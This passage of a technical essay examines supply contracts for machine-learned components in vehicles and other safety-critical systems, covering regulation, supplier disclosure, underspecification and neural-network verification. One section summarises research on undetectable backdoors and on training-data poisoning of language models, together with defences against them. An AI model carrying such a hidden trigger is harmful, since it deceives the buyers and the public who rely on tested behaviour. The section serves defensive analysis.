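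The examples from the two papers also form a circular dependency when combined. The seller of the traffic sign component assumes that the integrator has documented how the car's parts interact. The integrator guarantees this documentation on the assumption that the seller has documented the component. If each waits for the other, both contracts hold even though neither company writes anything. A schedule can solve this, for instance by requiring the integrator to deliver a draft of the interface first.

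Heidemann and colleagues applied the method to an automated parking system, the inspection robot and an interface that reads brain signals. The laws on cars were already in Section B, and the July 2026 amendment moved machinery there too, so Article 25 will not apply directly to the parking system or the robot as product components. It will still apply directly to the brain interface if the interface counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The method does not depend on the Act, and companies could use it to fill in a development interface agreement.

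### Assumptions, checks and changes

The table compares the four sets of rules. The aviation row combines EASA's guidance with its existing rules for changes to certified aircraft.

| Rules | Who states the assumptions | Who verifies them | What a change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The supplier, if it has no customer yet; otherwise both companies | The company that builds the component into the vehicle | An analysis of its effects, then a repeat of the affected safety work |
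| EASA | The applicant for certification | The applicant, under EASA's supervision | Classification as minor or major; a major change needs approval from EASA |
| FDA change control plan | The device manufacturer | The manufacturer, with tests that the FDA has reviewed | Release without a new review if the change is in the plan and passes; otherwise possibly a new review |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | The provider and supplier decide in their agreement what to disclose | The provider, in some cases with an outside assessor | A new assessment after a substantial modification |

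In every row, the company responsible for the finished product must verify the assumptions, even when another company wrote them. This is sensible because only the responsible company knows both the component and its surroundings. However, a small manufacturer may then have to check the work of a much larger supplier that has little reason to cooperate.

Only the FDA's plan sets acceptance criteria for a future version. The other rules start with an analysis of the change after someone has proposed it. If developers retrain a network every few weeks, that analysis could take longer than the retraining. Car and aircraft manufacturers could include a similar plan in their supply contracts, but under the rules in the table it would not replace any approval the authority requires.

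### When the supplier will not disclose

Training data and network weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so a supplier may refuse to show them to a customer who could become a competitor. Some data also contain personal information or belong to someone else. The manufacturer can still measure much of what it needs without access to the data or weights.

| What the manufacturer needs to know | Can it find out by testing? | What the supplier could disclose instead of the data |
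|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in each situation | Yes, with its own labelled images | Nothing further |
| Which people or conditions the training data lack | Only if it guesses where to look | Counts of images by clothing, age, weather and light |
| Whether the network has already seen the test images | Not reliably | A list of public data sets used; the manufacturer keeps its own images secret |
| Whether two suppliers' networks are likely to fail together | Yes, but it takes many tests | The names of any shared data sets or base models |
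| Whether the network has changed | Only if the change affects the tests | A version number and a digital fingerprint of the weights |

Such counts can help a customer decide what to test. SMIRK had trouble with the construction worker, and a customer who had seen a list of the simulated people in its training data, even without the images, would have had a reason to test the detector on road workers.

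When a regulator needs information that the customer is not allowed to see, the supplier can send it directly to the regulator. The FDA allows this through a *master file*, in which a supplier submits confidential information about a component. With the supplier's permission, the device manufacturer refers to the file in its application, and the FDA can review details that the manufacturer never sees. An independent assessor could review a supplier's confidential information for a car manufacturer in the same way, but the manufacturer would have to trust the assessor's judgement about a vehicle for which it remains responsible.

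The AI Act does not fully settle how much a supplier may withhold. Article 25(4) places a general duty on suppliers but does not list what they must provide. The article contains a specific list only for cases where a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. The original provider must then supply technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also expressly protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. According to a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets.

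The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. A manufacturer has the most influence before it chooses a supplier, when it can require the counts, the version notices and access for an independent tester as conditions of purchase. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can choose another supplier, pay for more tests of its own, or use the component only in conditions where those tests give enough evidence.

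## Can a contract capture learned behaviour?

A supplier can disclose its data, test results and even the network's weights, and still be unable to tell a customer what the network will do with an image it has never processed. This raises doubts about contracts for learned components in general. The four main objections are that nobody can write the specification, that passing a test leaves much of the behaviour unchecked, that safety is a property of the whole system, and that proofs about networks cover very little.

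### Learning without a specification

When a program calculates income tax, there is a correct answer for every valid input, and as Kästner and colleagues point out, nobody would accept a program that worked for only 98% of users. Learned components have no such standard, because developers use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. If they could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example, they would program that definition instead of training a model.

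Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, think specifications for learned components are hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task amounts to imitating human judgement. They ask, for example, how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects.

A numerical limit on missed pedestrians does not remove the problem, because testing against the limit requires labels, and people may disagree about whether a child in a pushchair counts as a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues note that no amount of training removes the errors this disagreement causes, although better data collection can reduce them. Suppose labellers are evenly split on 2% of images, and each image carries one person's label. Even an ideal detector would then count as wrong on about 1% of images, so nobody could use those labels to test a limit of 0.5%.

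The best reply is that ordinary specifications have gaps too. Kästner and colleagues observe that most are informal, many omit side effects or resource use, and some software has no written specification. Meyer's courier contract does not specify the route or the vehicle, and it works because the customer relies only on delivery within four hours. A component's contract likewise has to cover only what the rest of the system relies on. The braking controller relies on the distance to the obstacle, which engineers can measure without defining a pedestrian.

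Seshia and colleagues would instead specify the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement does not mention the learned component. To test the component itself, they would accept an approximate specification inferred from its behaviour. Engineers can also calculate the component's requirement from the rest of the system, as in the taxiing example.

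However, the minimum-distance rule avoids defining a pedestrian only because it treats all objects alike. If a car must give way to a person waiting at a crossing but not to a litter bin beside it, the requirements for the whole car must refer to pedestrians, and specifying the whole car still leaves "pedestrian" undefined. The reply therefore works well for distances, positions and speeds, but much less well for categories.

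### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even with agreed labels, a test score may not determine how a network behaves elsewhere. Suppose one pedestrian detector relies on seeing legs and another on seeing heads. In the test data, the legs are hidden in 1% of encounters and the head in another 1%, so each detector misses 1% of pedestrians. On a street where parked cars hide the legs in 30% of encounters, the first detector misses 30% of pedestrians and the second still misses 1%, although both had the same score on the acceptance test.

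D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers' accuracy varied by only ±0.11 percentage points around 75.9% on the normal test, but by far more on corrupted images. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also diverged when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

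So even if a supplier only reruns the same training program on the same data, it cannot assume that the old network's results for snow apply to the new one.

A defender of contracts can reply that both pedestrian detectors met the contract, because it covered only traffic like that in the test data. If the manufacturer also needs the detector to work beside parked cars, the contract should set a separate limit for that situation. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests* for this purpose, which measure how a model performs under specific changes that matter in use. A supplier could train several networks, choose the one that does best on these tests, and confirm the choice on fresh data.

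Stress tests work only for conditions that someone has thought of. Engineers might include parked cars and snow but overlook road workers' reflective clothing. Underspecification makes such gaps more serious, because the test score doesn't show which ones matter for a particular network.

### Behaviour hidden on purpose

An honest supplier delivers one of many equally good networks by chance, but a dishonest supplier could add a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a backdoor can escape every efficient test. In their example, a bank buys a program for assessing loan applications, and the supplier could later sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

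The paper has two main results, which apply to different models and rest on different assumptions.

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outputs for chosen inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The complete model and its training data | Models trained by certain methods based on random features | Certain mathematical problems, such as some concerning lattices, have no efficient solution |

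"Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The first result means that a tester who sees only the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so a longer acceptance test would not help. The assumption is standard in cryptography. The second result is more surprising because the tester can inspect everything, but it does not cover the deep networks that cars normally use.

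The second result also limits what anyone can prove about a model. Goldwasser and colleagues suppose that a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers and that such a backdoor exists for it. They show that some classifiers would then be indistinguishable from robust ones to any efficient program, even though a small change to any input could alter their answer. For such a training method, no efficient program can always confirm that a robust classifier is robust, because that program would tell the two kinds apart.

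Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to such secrecy for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the hidden rule that decides which inputs trigger it. A defender who has the model, knows the procedure and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule in the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction, which is consistent with the theory.

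Kaneko's result does not show how to detect a backdoor, and the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger it. A dishonest supplier who controls the whole training process can also add a backdoor by means other than labels. The result is therefore more useful to a manufacturer whose honest supplier bought poisoned data than to one whose supplier is dishonest.

The acceptance test is still valid for ordinary traffic. Altered inputs hardly ever arise by chance, so a backdoor does not noticeably change the miss rate in a random sample of encounters. The backdoor matters when someone deliberately chooses inputs that trigger it. A contract can state the assumption that nobody who knows about a backdoor will use it, but engineers then have to justify that assumption without a test.

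Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences that do not require detecting the backdoor:

- The supplier can prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, including its random choices. This suits a customer that buys only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the supplier also provides the expertise.
- The customer can train the delivered model a little further, but some backdoors survive this.
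- The customer can add random noise to each input. This requires a known limit on how much an attacker may alter the input, and too much noise makes the model useless.

A manufacturer can also enforce safety outside the network, as with the separate laser scanner described earlier. A backdoor in the camera component then cannot prevent braking for obstacles that the scanner detects, though it could still cause needless braking.

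### Safety as a property of the whole system

Contracts divide a system into parts, but safety may not be divisible in the same way. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements. Kästner and colleagues quote a related remark that the requirements specialist Michael Jackson made at a seminar: "the physical world has no compositionality."

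In one example, a house has separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. Each controller can meet its specification while the fan blows heated air out of an open window. No data pass between the controllers, so examining their interfaces would not reveal the problem. A full description of each controller's effect on the temperature would have to include the room layout, the airflow and the behaviour of all the other devices.

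A car also interacts with its driver. Suppose an emergency braking system misses few pedestrians, and its safety case relies on the driver to brake when the system misses one. Partly because the system works so well, the driver may start to look at a phone after months without an incident. The camera component, the controller and the brakes still satisfy their contracts, but the safety case's assumption about the driver no longer holds.

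The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of models. Kästner and colleagues show a version of Baidu's Apollo driving system with 18 learned models. These form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, not counting interactions with conventional software, the road and other drivers. Engineers can inspect the pairs but not every larger group.

The best reply is that engineers can first analyse the whole system to find which combinations of actions and conditions could cause an accident, then turn the results into requirements on the components. In the house, the analysis could lead to a requirement that the heating switch off while a window is open. For the car, it could lead to a component that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

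The theorem behind independent development also shows where the objection applies. When the theorem's conditions hold and no contract is broken, an accident can happen only if the system's contract omitted something or the model of the world was wrong, as in three of the crashes in the motorway simulations.

Kästner and colleagues add that people have to divide complex systems anyway, because nobody can think about all the parts at once, and that imperfect divisions usually work. Designers can also prepare for conflicts they have not identified. If the cruise control, the emergency braking system and the map each propose a speed, the car can always choose the lowest. A contract can guarantee this rule for any combination of proposals. The rule reduces the risk of hitting something ahead, but not the risk of being hit from behind.

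Contracts written after a careful study of the whole system are better than contracts written component by component. But no analysis can show that its list of interactions is complete, so engineers still have to test the assembled vehicle and investigate what happens on the road.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

A mathematical proof covers more cases than any test, so one might hope to prove that a network satisfies its contract. Most proofs about image networks concern *local robustness*. A network f is locally robust around an image x if small changes to the image never change its answer:

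f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than ε

The limit ε is usually tiny. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 allows each value to rise or fall by two steps, which a person would hardly notice.

To prove this, a verifier can start with the range of each pixel value and calculate a range for each neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is still above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network is robust around that image. The simplest version of this calculation ignores that neurons depend on the same inputs. For example, two neurons might always have equal outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always 0, but the two ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The verifier can narrow such ranges by splitting the problem into smaller cases, but splitting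 every case in two 20 times produces about a million cases to check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of such programs. In the main part of the competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two people wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

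| Set of problems | Numbers that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, deliberately hard set | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

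The competition's problems are selected, so the 94% can't be read as the share of ordinary images for which the winner could settle robustness. Many of the image sets leave out problems that a simple method can solve, and the competition favours networks that verifiers can handle. Its version of the YOLO object detector, for instance, has a much smaller main network than the original and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of that network's problems change only a single pixel. The proofs also depend on the verifiers working correctly. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer even for the winner, and they want future verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

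Making a network provably robust also lowers its accuracy. One network trained to make proofs easier correctly classified 83.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Its *certified accuracy*, the share of images that it classified correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness at 2/255, was 66.0%. When the researchers trained the same kind of network for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and certified accuracy to 35.5%.

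Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that a network is correct, because a network that answers "pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and proven robust, but it is a rate measured on sampled images, so it relies on the same assumption about the mix of situations as an ordinary test.

The region around each image also contains a huge number of images, but their colour values all stay close to the original's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one or two steps, one proof covers 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Yet the proof usually does not cover the same scene moved sideways by one pixel, because the move changes some values by far more than two steps, for example at the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall. One set of problems in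 the competition considers a moving camera, but it covers movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. On the road, the next image would lie far outside that range.

Proofs work much better for networks with a few numerical inputs. The ACAS Xu networks receive five measurements, such as the position and speed of another aircraft, and recommend a turn. The properties cover whole ranges of these measurements, and the winner settled all 186 problems within about two minutes each. A contract for such a network can therefore include a guarantee that engineers can fully prove or refute. The proof still assumes correct measurements, which in many vehicles have to come from another learned component.

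The verification problems that use generated images most closely resemble the camera component's guarantee in the braking example. One network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, so a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every input within small ranges. The winner found counterexamples in 12 of the 21 cases, and developers could use these counterexamples to improve the estimator.

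A proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces glare from a low sun, the proof does not cover glare. The contract must therefore assume that the generated images represent what a real camera would record, and engineers can test that assumption only on samples.

### From timing to meaning

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish three strengths of guarantee: a *deterministic* guarantee rules out failures, a *probabilistic* one rules them out with a certain probability, and a *statistical* one limits the error rate with a stated confidence. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for learned components in an uncertain environment and see no practical way to obtain tight probabilistic ones, so they aim for statistical guarantees. For individual contract terms, however, much stronger guarantees are often possible. The table starts with the terms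 that a contract can express and check best.

| Guarantee | How well a contract can express it | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data types, value ranges and timing | Exactly | On every result, during operation |
| Limits on the commands that reach the brakes or motors | Exactly, in terms of a model of the vehicle | By blocking commands that break them, if the measurements are right |
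| Behaviour of a network with a few numerical inputs | Exactly | Often by proof over the whole permitted range |
| Robustness around particular images | Exactly, for changes to pixel values | By proof for many networks, but only near those images |
| Error rate in a listed situation | Precisely, once people agree on the labels and the mix of cases | By tests on samples, with a confidence level |
| Good behaviour in situations nobody listed, or no hidden behaviour | Only in general terms | By searching for failures, without assurance of finding them |
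| Correct understanding of an image or instruction | Only through examples and human judgement | By asking people to review cases |

An error rate is usually more informative about safety than a proof of robustness, but it is harder to check. A manufacturer therefore cannot use only the terms near the top of the table.

Instructions are at least as difficult to specify in a contract as images. If a passenger tells a driverless taxi to "stop by the entrance", a contract can require the taxi to respond within two seconds and stop only where it is legal, but it cannot define which entrance the passenger means when the building has three.

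One set of problems in the competition shows the limits of proofs about language. Its designers collected different wordings of the same sentence, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned each wording into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to the correct category. The proof does not cover wordings whose points lie outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers.

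Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement about meaning with one that is easier to check. They can require the taxi to show the chosen entrance on a map and wait for confirmation, instead of requiring it to understand the passenger. Similarly, they can replace "brake for pedestrians" with a requirement to brake for any solid object above a certain size in the car's path. The car will also brake for an empty cardboard box, and it still will not predict that a person at the kerb is about to cross.
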